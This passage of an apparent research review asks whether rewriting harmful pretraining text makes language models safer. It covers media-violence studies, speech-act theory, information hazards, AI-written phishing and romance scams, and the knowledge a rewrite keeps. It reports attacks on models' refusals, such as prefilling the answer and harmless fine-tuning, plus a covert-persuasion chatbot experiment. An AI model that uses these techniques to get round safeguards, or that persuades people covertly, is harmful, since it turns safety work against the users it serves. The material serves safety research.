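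Most of these studies report a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues (2010), in *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, found correlations with aggressive behaviour of 0.21 in the better experiments, 0.26 in the better surveys and 0.20 in the better studies that followed people over time. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in aggression that goes along with exposure, which is 4% for a correlation of 0.2.

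Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed the same data in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*. They found signs that experiments with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and these signs were stronger among the experiments that Anderson and colleagues had rated as better. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that violent games had a very small effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments. The survey correlations looked largely unbiased, but a survey can't show whether violent games make children aggressive or aggressive children choose violent games.

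Studies that follow the same children over time can partly reduce that problem by adjusting for how aggressive each child was at the start. In *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time*, Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 participants aged 9 to 19. Children who played violent games one standard deviation more than average later scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher on physical aggression, or 0.08 after further adjustments. In *Do Longitudinal Studies Support Long-Term Relationships Between Aggressive Game Play and Youth Aggressive Behaviour?*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 such samples and estimated a correlation of 0.06, which they considered too small to matter in practice.

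To avoid picking a favourable analysis, Przybylski and Weinstein published their plan for *Violent Video Game Engagement Is Not Associated With Adolescents' Aggressive Behaviour* (2019) before analysing data on 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They used official age ratings to measure how violent each game was and asked the teenagers' carers about aggressive behaviour. They found no significant link. In 2020 the American Psychological Association resolved that there was not enough evidence to say that violent games cause violent behaviour, but it stood by a small, reliable association with milder aggression such as yelling and pushing.

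The two sides of the debate over violent games disagree less than it seems. If the games make children more aggressive at all, the average effect is small, and some of the disagreement is about whether an effect of that size deserves attention.

Harmful text may affect models more than violent media affects children. A child who plays a violent game also learns from parents, friends and school, while a base model has learned almost everything from text. Gehman and colleagues made GPT-2 far more toxic by training it further on toxic documents, and no study of video games has found an effect of that size. Researchers can also train two otherwise identical models on different text and compare them, which gives much better evidence of cause than a survey of teenagers.

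### Adults who object to what is on the screen

Psychologists use the term active mediation for an adult talking with a child about what the child is watching. ShortCutsTV reports an experiment by Miranda and colleagues (2009) in which children watched a violent cartoon clip with an adult who disapproved of aggression. These children were significantly less aggressive, towards toys and in what they said, than children in a control group.

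The adult may have to stay nearby for this to work. In *Effect of Co-Observers' Sanctions and Adult Presence on Imitative Aggression* (Hicks, 1968), an adult watched a film with a child and praised or criticised the attacker in it. The comments affected how much children copied the attacker if the adult stayed in the room while they played, but had little effect if the adult left. This fits Bandura's account, since a child who knows how to attack the doll may hold back in front of someone who has just condemned the attack. Similarly, most of the reduction in toxic text from conditional training depends on supplying the good label again when the model writes.

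What the adult says also seems to matter. *Factual and Evaluative Approaches to Modifying Children's Responses to Violent Television* (Nathanson, 2004) compared explaining how a programme was made with criticising its characters, and found that criticism worked better. Telling a child that the punches are fake doesn't make the characters' behaviour less attractive. Similarly, models trained on documents containing plausible false claims still believed them even when the documents warned that they were false, although the problem there was belief rather than imitation.

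Outside the laboratory, the effects appear to be modest. In *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?*, Collier and colleagues (2016) combined 57 studies of active mediation, rules about what children may watch, and simply watching together. They found small but significant relations with outcomes that included aggression. Relations found in surveys may partly reflect other differences between families, because parents who discuss television with their children probably discuss other things with them too.

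Active mediation is the closest that this research comes to rewriting, but the child still sees the cartoon, while a model trained on a rewritten page never sees the original. A better human counterpart to rewriting would be a parent who describes a fight instead of letting the child watch it. Commenting on the cartoon is more like the method of Minder and colleagues, who left harmful documents in the training data and added a persona's reactions.

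Even if the fight were only described, the child might still learn how to do it. Bandura counts verbal description as a form of modelling and gives the example of people learning to assemble and operate complicated equipment from a manual. He adds that words often convey less than a demonstration or a picture. Similarly, in the experiments on trading voyages, models learned the charter's rules less effectively from documents that only described them than from documents that also showed dispatchers following them.

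Disapproval can also set a bad example. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a longitudinal study of children, cites Patterson and Cobb's argument that parents who punish aggression by force show their children how to use force. The film in which Rocky got a spanking had the same problem. A rewriting model could make this mistake by turning a racist post into an equally hostile attack on racists. SafeLM's rewrites largely avoid this because the instructions ask the model to write like a patient adult explaining things to children.

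### A child watching and a model training

Bandura's four conditions for copying show how differently a base model learns.

| Condition | A child watching a film | A model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The child may look away or notice something else | The loss normally covers every token |
| Memory | The child stores the acts as images or words | Each document slightly changes the weights |
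| Skill | The child may be too small or clumsy to copy the act | Producing text is the skill that training develops |
| Reason to act | The child holds back if it expects punishment | The model continues whatever text it gets |

The differences in skill and motive weaken the comparison most. A child can watch Rocky without practising boxing, but a model that trains on the parcel email practises producing it.

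A base model also has no learned behavior to suppress. The same probabilities determine what it can write and what it does write, and the difference between them depends on the opening text. In the "vermin" example, the model was less likely to use the insult in a news report only because the insult was less common there than in hostile posts.

Consequences in a story therefore also affect a model differently from a child. Suppose a training document contains the parcel email and then describes the sender's arrest. The arrest comes after the email, so it cannot affect how the model predicts the email's words. Given the scam's first line, the model may well write the rest and then add an arrest. A child might be put off by the arrest, but the model has only learned what tends to come next. The arrest might still influence the character the model later takes on as an assistant, since descriptions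 of AI behaviour can do that, but this would be a different process from a child's fear of a spanking.

Post-training is a little more like childhood. The resulting assistant may refuse to write the scam even though it still can, just as a child who has seen Rocky punished may not copy him despite being able to. But the similarity is in the behaviour, and it doesn't require the assistant to expect punishment.

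The comparison with childhood also suggests that models should be trained on difficult material late and that what they learn early lasts longest. Maini and colleagues propose a version of the second idea, the Outer Onion Hypothesis, which holds that post-training can remove risks near the surface, but that risks a model absorbs early in pretraining lie in its core and are much harder to remove. The Bobo doll experiments don't test these ideas, since they lasted less than an hour per child. The evidence from models is mixed. Sam and colleagues' results fit the idea of introducing difficult material late with ordinary sampling but not with guided decoding, and in *Alignment Pretraining* documents about misaligned AI did more harm when they were included only late in pretraining.

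### Testing for what the model has learned

The 1965 experiment is more useful as a guide to testing. The children who saw Rocky punished had learned how to attack the doll, but this became clear only when they were offered juice and stickers to show what they knew. Anyone who watched only the first play session would have thought that the punishment had kept them from learning. A developer who tests a model only with plain harmful requests can make the same mistake. The SafeLM variants looked about equally safe until they had further training on mathematics.

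The counterpart of juice and stickers for a model is anything that makes a harmful answer more likely without teaching the model how to write it. A tester can write the first words of the answer, open with several angry sentences, or train the model further on harmless text. If a model trained on rewritten text then writes convincing scams as readily as an ordinary model, the rewriting mainly affected when the model writes scams rather than its ability to write them. Further training on harmful examples is harder to interpret, because the model may learn to write scams from the test itself. It would help to compare the model with one that never trained on the subject, which should need more examples to write scams equally well.

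Studies of children don't show how such a test would come out, or whether a rewritten page teaches less than the original. They also provide little evidence about harms that depend on precise instructions. The acts in Rocky's film were simple enough for a four-year-old to copy after one viewing, and the version with the punishment showed all of them. Unlike that version, a rewrite can condemn an act and also leave out how to do it. How much the omission helps depends on whether the harm comes from the insult or the instructions.

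## Which harms lie in the text itself, and which in what it tells the reader?

One way to sort harmful texts is to consider whether each would still be harmful if it were rewritten as a dry textbook passage that kept every fact. A scam message demanding a parcel redelivery fee would become a description of the fraud, which wouldn't trick anyone into paying. A death threat would become a report that one person threatened another, and a string of slurs would become a statement that the writer despises some group. The harm in these cases lies in the text itself. But a working synthesis route for a poison is harmful because of what it tells the reader, so it is as dangerous in a textbook as on an extremist forum, and probably easier to follow.

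This textbook test shows how much harm rewriting can remove from a document, but not what a model could still write after training on the rewritten version, which matters more for some harms than for others.

### Acting with words

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Austin distinguished an utterance's force, meaning which of these acts it performs, from its content. An utterance can also affect its hearers, for example by frightening or persuading them. Rewriting a text in the style of a textbook keeps its content but changes its force, so that a threat becomes a statement about a threat.

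An utterance has a given force only under certain conditions. Someone without the authority to name a ship can't name it by announcing a name. But an insincere promise is still a promise. In the parcel email, the sender promises a delivery they never intend to make, and the fraud works because the victim can't see their intentions.

The philosopher Rae Langton used Austin's ideas to argue that some speech itself subordinates people, rather than only causing others to do so. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Langton's “Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts”* explain the argument with a "Whites only" sign. The sign ranks Black people as inferior, makes it legitimate to turn them away, and deprives them of a right. Langton argues that a certain kind of pornography subordinates women in a similar way, but that a documentary or police report with the same content would not. A historian can likewise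 describe the sign without excluding anyone.

The notes raise two difficulties. One is that people can use a text in ways its author never intended, such as treating a serious documentary as pornography. Similarly, if a textbook quotes the parcel email in full, a fraudster can copy the quotation and send it. The other difficulty concerns authority. An umpire can call a fault but a spectator can't, and it is debatable whether pornographers are more like the umpire. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, Langton says that in many of Austin's examples it matters who is speaking and in what context. An anonymous abuser online lacks the authority to bar anyone from a café, but can still frighten someone with a threat.

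The most useful part of the theory for training data is that text alone does not threaten or defraud anyone. A scam email in a training set has no recipient, so the harm comes only later, when a person sends something the model wrote or a chatbot addresses it to its user.

### Facts that are dangerous in any voice

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The definition leaves out false information, and a footnote also excludes speech acts, such as a dictator's order to invade a country.

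Bostrom divides these hazards partly by how the information reaches people, and the divisions show which hazards rewriting can remove. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop without further help. Both remain when the text is rewritten in the style of a textbook. An evocation hazard comes from how something is presented, since a vivid description can set off mental processes that "dry prose" does not, and rewriting removes most of this hazard. Rewriting can also remove what Bostrom calls a template hazard, in which people imitate a bad role model, sometimes without noticing. The nearest equivalent in a language model is picking up a persona from its training text.

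Rewriting harmful text could increase risk by drawing attention to especially potent ideas. Bostrom warns that this can happen even when an idea is already public, because someone who wants to do harm would otherwise have many options to search through. The instructions for SafeLM's rewrites asked the model to explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive. That is sensible for a racist joke, but for a technical document it could produce a guide to which parts matter most.

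### Hate speech and harassment

The legal scholar Robert Post, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech*, distinguishes four ways to define hate speech: by the harms it causes, such as violence or discrimination; by the kinds of words it uses; by its connection with human dignity; or by the ideas it conveys. A textbook rewrite removes the abusive words and no longer degrades anybody, so it deals well with the definitions based on words and dignity.

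Ideas are harder to deal with. A racist treatise may already be in dry academic prose without slurs, so making only its tone more neutral would change little. The textbook test therefore has to apply only to the facts a text states. A good textbook would say who made the treatise's claims and explain what is wrong with them.

Hate speech harms the people it targets, and may harm others if it persuades its readers to discriminate. Writing it takes almost no special knowledge, but harassment sometimes depends on a fact, as when someone publishes a victim's home address so that strangers will turn up there. The address is just as dangerous in a polite sentence, so a developer should delete it.

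### Fraud messages

A fraudulent message harms its recipient by looking genuine. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of how people judge such messages, concludes from earlier research that whether a message looks genuine depends on the information in it, the persuasion strategies it uses, its apparent sender, and whether the request fits the norms of the recipient's workplace. Writing a convincing message doesn't require technical expertise, but knowing something about the recipient helps.

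Researchers have measured how much it helps by sending phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors each email to one person. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. To produce the tailored emails, a program searched the web for each person's email address, and open language models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised the results and wrote the message.

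| Type of email | Emails sent | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Tailored, by a model | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

For generic emails, it made little difference whether a person or a model wrote them. Tailoring made a large difference, and people were much better at it than the models. But the models' emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the 100 tailored emails by people took nearly 12 hours to write, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The university's filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

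Stronger models may have closed the gap with people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), 54% of participants clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. However, the study had only 101 participants in four groups, and with about 25 people in each, it could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between experts and AI. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate emails instead of counting clicks. Participants found model-written emails less suspicious than a comparison set of phishing emails, and the ones they found most suspicious tended to be poorly personalised.

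The personal details in these experiments came from public information about the targets, not from scam emails in the training data. Removing every phishing email from pretraining would not affect that source.

### Disinformation and political persuasion

Disinformation harms people who believe it, and sometimes others, as when parents refuse a vaccine for their child. Rewriting it in a different voice doesn't help, because a false claim about a vaccine would probably mislead more people if it appeared in a textbook. The rewrite has to deny the claim. This fits the earlier experiments, in which models still treated false documents as true when warnings were attached.

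It takes little knowledge to invent a plausible falsehood, and a text can be persuasive without containing one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a set of experiments published in 2025, compared how much different versions of a chatbot changed people's opinions. After accounting for the total number of claims a chatbot made, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate claims made it more persuasive.

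The number of claims seems to matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

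The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Much of its advantage therefore came from delivering a lot of information quickly, an ability that also makes a chatbot useful for homework. Dry text can still persuade, and a developer can't remove this ability by rewriting propaganda.

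*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI persuasion had sizeable effects on what people did as well as on what they thought. In a separate experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk about the subject, and persuasion is much weaker when people haven't. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, it argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, that group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single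 openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. These shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a vote on a proposed monthly payment of $1,500.

The main obstacle was that 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. A political slant that a model picks up from its training data may therefore have little effect when users rarely raise the subject. It could matter more when people ask directly for voting advice.

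### Encouragement of self-harm, and sexual text about children

Text that encourages self-harm is dangerous because it expresses approval and puts pressure on a vulnerable reader. "You'd be better off gone" contains no information, and writing it takes no special knowledge. A textbook could explain, without encouraging anyone, that members of some online forums say such things to one another.

With self-harm, the person at risk is often the one talking to the chatbot, who may not have asked for anything harmful. With fraud, the user is usually the offender and the victim is somebody else. The model's default behavior therefore matters especially for self-harm, and a kinder voice in the training data seems most likely to help there. A neutral voice may not be enough. Journalists have guidelines for reporting suicides with care because even factual coverage can affect vulnerable readers.

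Sexual text about children can harm a real child whom it describes, or a child to whom an adult sends it as part of grooming. It can also make abuse seem normal or desirable to people inclined to commit it. Writing such text takes no special knowledge. A clinical account of abuse for social workers doesn't present the abuse sexually, so the harm mostly disappears under the textbook test. That result doesn't entitle a developer to keep the original in order to rewrite it.

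### What a model can still write on request

Rewriting is most likely to change what a model writes when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Mendu and colleagues collected 10,376 open-ended continuations from language models and judged 26.7% of them harmful. Some were misinformation in response to harmless-looking prompts about vaccines. A model trained mostly on careful explanations of the same subjects should produce fewer such continuations.

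A direct request is different, because a fluent writer who knows what a scam is can write one. Rewriting the text, like deleting it, mostly leaves this ability in place. It also supplies some of the knowledge, because each warning has to describe how the scam works.

The text of a romance scam may reveal little of the fraud. A stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks before suggesting an investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people, 87% only made contact and built trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 reported using ChatGPT daily.

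The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a human and a language model posing as one. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model got 46% to comply, and the human partners got 18%. The sample is small, and the two partners recommended different kinds of app. The human partners were also university staff with only six hours of training, so the gap may not hold against experienced scammers. The volunteers described the model as a good listener who was always pleasant.

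Three widely used safety filters detected none of the romance-scam dialogues. Gressel and colleagues think the main reason is that supportive conversation looks harmless, and each message on its own is harmless. A pretraining filter would probably keep such messages too, and they would contain nothing harmful to rewrite. Developers wouldn't want to remove them anyway, since a model that couldn't write a warm message would be a poor assistant.

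Defences against these harms therefore have to work mostly at the point of use. A company can look for suspicious patterns across a whole conversation or account. Czybik and colleagues recommend measures that limit the damage once someone has clicked, such as requiring a second proof of identity so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

### When manner and detail both matter

Many harmful documents contain both hostile or deceptive language and information that someone could use to cause harm. A developer who treats the whole document the same way will handle part of it wrongly.

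**Malware.** Working malicious code does the same damage whatever the comments around it say, so it is still harmful under the textbook test. An attack often needs a message that persuades someone to open a file, and rewriting can turn that message into a description. Defenders need to know how known malware behaves and how to detect it. A rewrite can keep this information and leave out the code, though a detailed explanation may still help a skilled programmer build something similar. Leaving out the code is more worthwhile than leaving out the text of a scam email, because new malware usually takes more expertise to write.

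Extremist manuals often combine propaganda with practical instruction. The propaganda makes violence seem noble or necessary, and a historian can explain its appeal without reproducing it, but instructions for an attack are as usable in the historian's account as in the manual. A developer could rewrite the propaganda and delete the instructions, which again requires labels for passages and not only for whole documents.

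Text about self-harm can be dangerous because it encourages the act or because it describes a method, and text that does both is worse. A precise method is still dangerous when it follows a compassionate introduction. A rewrite for a prevention charity could leave out the method and keep the warning signs, ways to respond and sources of help. Mendu and colleagues give an example of a Qwen2 model that, despite its safety training, answered a question about self-harm with actionable suggestions.

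The fraud playbooks that Gressel and colleagues describe contain scripted dialogue and guidance on maintaining a false identity and handling objections. The scripts are useful mainly because workers can copy and paste them. The guidance teaches a skill, and it helped the operations quickly put new, inexperienced workers to use. Senior staff still took over to extract the money, which suggests that the playbooks didn't teach everything. A consumer guide has to describe the stages of the fraud so that people can recognise them, but it can leave out the scripts and the advice on choosing victims.

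In all four cases, the difficult part is deciding how much detail to keep. One way to decide is to compare what a hostile reader could do after reading the rewrite with what they could do after reading an ordinary encyclopedia. A calm tone is enough if the rewrite adds nothing to what they could do, but it doesn't make up for detail that saves them weeks of work.

The usual labels don't separate harm in the text itself from harm in what it tells the reader. In the scheme by Mendu and colleagues, the toxic class contains both praise of terrorism and detailed guides to financial fraud. A developer who rewrites everything in that class would handle the praise well but might preserve the instructions for fraud.

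### Material that developers must delete

Possessing sexual images of real children is a crime in most countries, and US federal law makes no exception for training a model. Each copy also repeats the harm to the child in the picture. A developer who finds such images in a web crawl must follow the legal procedure for reporting and removing them, and can't keep them to have a model turn them into written descriptions.

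The law on text varies more. The US federal definition of child pornography covers visual depictions, but prosecutors have used obscenity law against written stories. Canada's definition includes some written material. England and Wales criminalise possessing an item that contains advice or guidance on sexually abusing children. A developer that collects text from around the world and processes it in several countries would be unwise to rely on the most permissive of these laws. Leaving such text out also loses little training value, because a model can learn from child-protection organisations' material to recognise and refuse requests for it.

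Working passwords, card numbers and private addresses should also be deleted from training data. They are harmful only because they are accurate, and a model can learn about fraud and harassment without them.

### Harms by source

The last column assumes a competent rewrite that keeps the facts, drops the original wording and corrects false claims.

| Harm | What makes it harmful | Who is harmed | Special knowledge needed | What remains after rewriting |
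|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs, threats and harassment | Abuse or intimidation of a target | The target and others in the same group | None, apart from private details in some cases | Very little, if private details are deleted |
| Fraud messages | A false but believable request | The recipient | Little, though facts about the recipient help | How the trick works |
| Disinformation | A false claim that people believe | Believers and those their choices affect | Little | The claim, with a correction |
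| Encouragement of self-harm | Approval or pressure | A vulnerable reader, often the user | None | Very little |
| Sexual text about children | Sexual presentation of a child | Children | None | Very little, but the law may require deletion |
| Fraud playbooks | Scripts and practical guidance | Future victims | Some | The stages of the fraud, and any guidance left in |
| Extremist manuals | Propaganda and instructions | The public and recruits | Little for propaganda, more for attacks | Any instructions left in |
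| Self-harm methods | Precise detail, made worse by encouragement | A vulnerable reader | Some | Any method left in |
| Malware | Working code, often with a deceptive message | Computer users and organisations | Usually considerable | Any code or design details left in |
| Biological and chemical weapons procedures | Accurate technical information | Potentially very many people | A great deal | Nearly all the danger, unless the steps are removed |

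## Why does rewriting leave weapons-relevant knowledge in place?

A developer who rewrites a harmful document wants to change its voice and stance but keep its information. In a weapons procedure, the information itself is dangerous. A model can still learn the procedure from a rewritten page that keeps the materials, the quantities and the order of the steps. If the developer removes those details, any gain in safety comes from the deletion rather than from the new voice and stance.

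### One recipe in several voices

A harmless procedure shows the problem. Here is a recipe for olive-oil soap, written as a boast:

> Shop soap is for mugs. I tip 64 g of lye into 160 g of water, let it cool to 40°C, stir it into 500 g of olive oil until it thickens, and pour it into a mould. I cut it two days later, and after six weeks on the shelf it beats anything you can buy.

As a warning:

> Making soap at home can blind you. People tip 64 g of lye, which burns skin, into 160 g of water, and the mixture gets dangerously hot. When it has cooled to 40°C, they stir it into 500 g of olive oil until it thickens, and pour it into a mould. They cut it after two days, while it is still harsh, then have to leave it for six weeks. Trying this without goggles and gloves is unsafe.

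As a lecture:

> Lye turns fat into soap and glycerol. For a small batch, a soap-maker dissolves 64 g of lye in 160 g of water, cools the solution to 40°C, stirs it into 500 g of olive oil until the mixture thickens, and pours it into a mould. After two days the maker cuts the soap into bars, which need another six weeks to harden.

And as a lecture without the details:

> Lye turns fat into soap and glycerol. A soap-maker dissolves the lye in water, stirs it into a fat such as olive oil until the mixture thickens, and pours it into a mould. Lye causes serious burns, so this is best left to people with training.

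To count what survives rewriting, we need to define what makes a text usable. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), a study of hazardous biology questions, treats an answer as actionable if it contains procedures, conditions, quantities, materials or details specific to a dangerous agent. The first four also appear in harmless instructions, such as a recipe for soap.

| Version | Materials | Quantities | Conditions | Steps | Total |
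|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Warning | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Lecture | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Lecture without details | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The warning and the full lecture keep everything, and both are arguably better recipes than the boast. A beginner would learn about the heat and the goggles from the warning. The lecture explains the reaction, which would help someone adapt the recipe to another oil.

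The short lecture omits more than half of the details, but some of the missing ones are easy to recover. A gram of olive oil needs about 0.135 g of lye, and soap-makers usually use 5% less so that none is left over. For 500 g of oil, that gives 64 g. A model trained on a page about soap chemistry could work this out. Leaving details out helps much more when no other page supplies them. The count also treats all details as equally important, although a single missing condition might make a difficult procedure fail.

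### Instructions that pull both ways

The instructions for SafeLM's rewrites contain the same conflict. In the version that worked best, Maini and colleagues told the rewriting model to "retain as much knowledge as possible" and not to eliminate any of the ideas, but also to use its discretion to filter out harmful ideas, quotes and knowledge. The model can follow both instructions in a lesson about lynching, because the history is worth knowing and the harm is mostly in the presentation. On a page about making a nerve agent, the knowledge itself is harmful, so a model with eight billion parameters has to decide page by page which instruction to follow.

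The researchers also revised the prompt by showing it to GPT-4o with a sample rewrite and asking how to change it so that rewrites left out less information. Keeping more information makes sense for history and medicine, but it makes the rewriting of weapons procedures worse because it preserves dangerous details.

SafeLM's rewriting model probably received few such procedures. Instructions for harmful acts should score 5 on the researchers' scale, and pages with that score were turned into refusals and moral lessons, which keep little of the original. The scoring prompt includes "WMD" as an example of a reason for a score. But a virology paper contains no insults, threats or crimes, so it would probably score 0 and SafeLM would train on it unaltered.

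The questions in *WMDP-Bio*, the usual test of this kind of knowledge, are also mostly inoffensive. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models from harmful fine-tuning, points out that they generally do not count as harmful requests. Many concern ordinary specialist knowledge, such as the advantages of one method of screening orders for synthetic DNA. A developer who chooses pages to rewrite by how offensive or criminal they seem will therefore miss much of the text that teaches such things, so the classifier also has to select pages by subject.

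### Restating a fact can make it easier to recall

If the rewriting model receives a technical page and keeps the details, a language model may learn them better from the rewrite than from the original.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) studied this gap by training models on biographies. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recall in that study rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when the training text stated the facts in several wordings instead of one. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) notes that five wordings were enough.

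Later work found similar results. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating one sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. After repetition, scores differed widely depending on how the fact was tested. Varied examples narrowed the gap to three or four percentage points. Developers already use varied examples deliberately to teach models facts. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), a model reads a document, invents ways to study it, and uses each one to write new training text. This text includes paraphrases and question-and-answer pairs, both of which resemble what a safety rewrite produces.

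Lee, Huang and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on rewriting. They chose 36 documents too recent for their models to have seen: computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports. They had a language model rewrite each one as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. They continued training their models on different mixtures, each with the same total number of tokens about the documents, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. These results are for a model with seven billion parameters, under conditions close to its original pretraining.

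| Text about the documents | Facts stated in the original | Inferences from those facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The same, plus the three new formats | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Only the three new formats | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model in the last row never trained on the originals, yet it did best on both kinds of question. It was worse than the other three trained models at predicting the originals' exact words, but much better than the model with no training on the documents. This is roughly what developers want from a safety rewrite, which is meant to remove the wording and keep the facts. The quality of the rewriting model made little difference, so developers can't expect a weaker one to remove the knowledge by accident.

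Two differences limit what this implies for SafeLM. The benefit came from training on several versions of each document, whereas Maini and colleagues rewrote each page only once. But they picked the format at random, so a procedure that appears on 20 similar web pages might be rewritten as a podcast, a lecture and a chat between friends. The benefit also depended on model size. A model with one billion parameters gained little from the new formats, and the advantage appeared at seven billion and grew in larger models. SafeLM has 1.7 billion, so it may be too small to show an effect that developers of large models should worry about.

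Plain paraphrases had almost no effect in the table. Lee, Huang and colleagues found that paraphrases help only when training uses small batches, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about them. A rewrite that only swaps a few words is therefore less of a concern than one that explains the subject afresh, which is what the instructions call for.

### The forbidden question in an invented world

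MedSafetyWorld, a fictional medical world created by Li and colleagues, is the closest thing to a direct test of rewriting on technical knowledge. It permits text that states what harm a drug does, but not text that identifies which drug causes a given harm.

The world has 10,000 drugs with names like "carvoraidon" and 1,500 possible outcomes. A program generated 20,000 links from single drugs to outcomes and 6,000 from pairs of drugs. It wrote each single-drug link in 1,400 sentence patterns, so the models had many chances to learn these facts. After pretraining on about 2.5 billion tokens, the models learned to refuse questions such as which two drugs might cause intermittent chills.

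An attack succeeded only if the model named a correct drug. This is stricter than the usual attack success rate, which can count a vague answer as long as the model doesn't refuse. If a model no longer refuses but lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, the attack fails, so the figures reflect knowledge as well as refusal.

| Treatment in pretraining | Attacker starts the answer | After harmless further training |
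|---|---|---|
| Delete the forbidden sentences | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them to call the effect dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Delete every sentence about a dangerous effect | Near zero | Near zero |
| Delete the forbidden sentences and add safety verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting probably did worse than deletion because the rewritten sentences still named the drug and kept the order that an attacker needs.

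After deletion, the models could still work backwards from the permitted sentences about dangerous effects. They may have learned how to do this from the safe outcomes, which they had read about in both directions. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found something similar with other invented facts. When all the training facts appeared as plain statements, a model could not produce any of the tested ones in a list format. When 5% of the other facts appeared as requests, it produced 38% of the tested facts, and at 20% it produced 74%, although the tested facts had appeared only as statements. Extra paraphrases in statement form barely helped. So a model can learn from harmless examples how to retrieve information, and removing the dangerous questions and answers doesn't prevent that. SafeLM's dialogues, in which a child asks and a parent explains, would give a model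 this kind of practice.

Li and colleagues see the fall in accuracy from 73.5% to 53.9% after deleting every dangerous effect as a severe loss of ability. Part of the fall comes from how they measured accuracy, because the permitted questions include some about dangerous side effects, which this model had never read about. If those questions made up a third of the test and the model got them all wrong, its score would fall to 49% even if it answered the others as well as before. The actual score was higher, so the loss may consist mostly of the deleted facts, with little damage to what else the model learned. The loss still matters, because a medical assistant should be able to warn about side effects.

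The verdicts in the last row had to be in pretraining to work well. With verdicts only in post-training, an attacker who wrote the start of the model's answer succeeded 44.2% of the time. In a harder version, where each drug causes a change in the body and a pair of these changes causes the outcome, verdicts at both stages reduced the same attack's success from 64.2% to 16.8%. But the verdicts only stop the model from using its knowledge, and further training can undo this.

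The exact percentages may not carry over to real models. The models tested had only 135 million parameters, and the rewrites came from fixed templates, whereas a capable rewriting model might have dropped the drug's name. The program also chose at random which outcomes counted as dangerous, so the models couldn't use common sense to tell a harmful question from a harmless one. Real models can, which should make their refusals more robust. These limitations don't change the basic result, because a rewrite that names the drug still gives the model a chance to learn the name.

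### Rewriting biology papers with false facts

Another possible way out of the dilemma is to keep the page's subject and structure but make the details wrong. In the soap recipe, 64 g of lye might become 20 g. A model trained on enough such pages might learn a procedure that fails.

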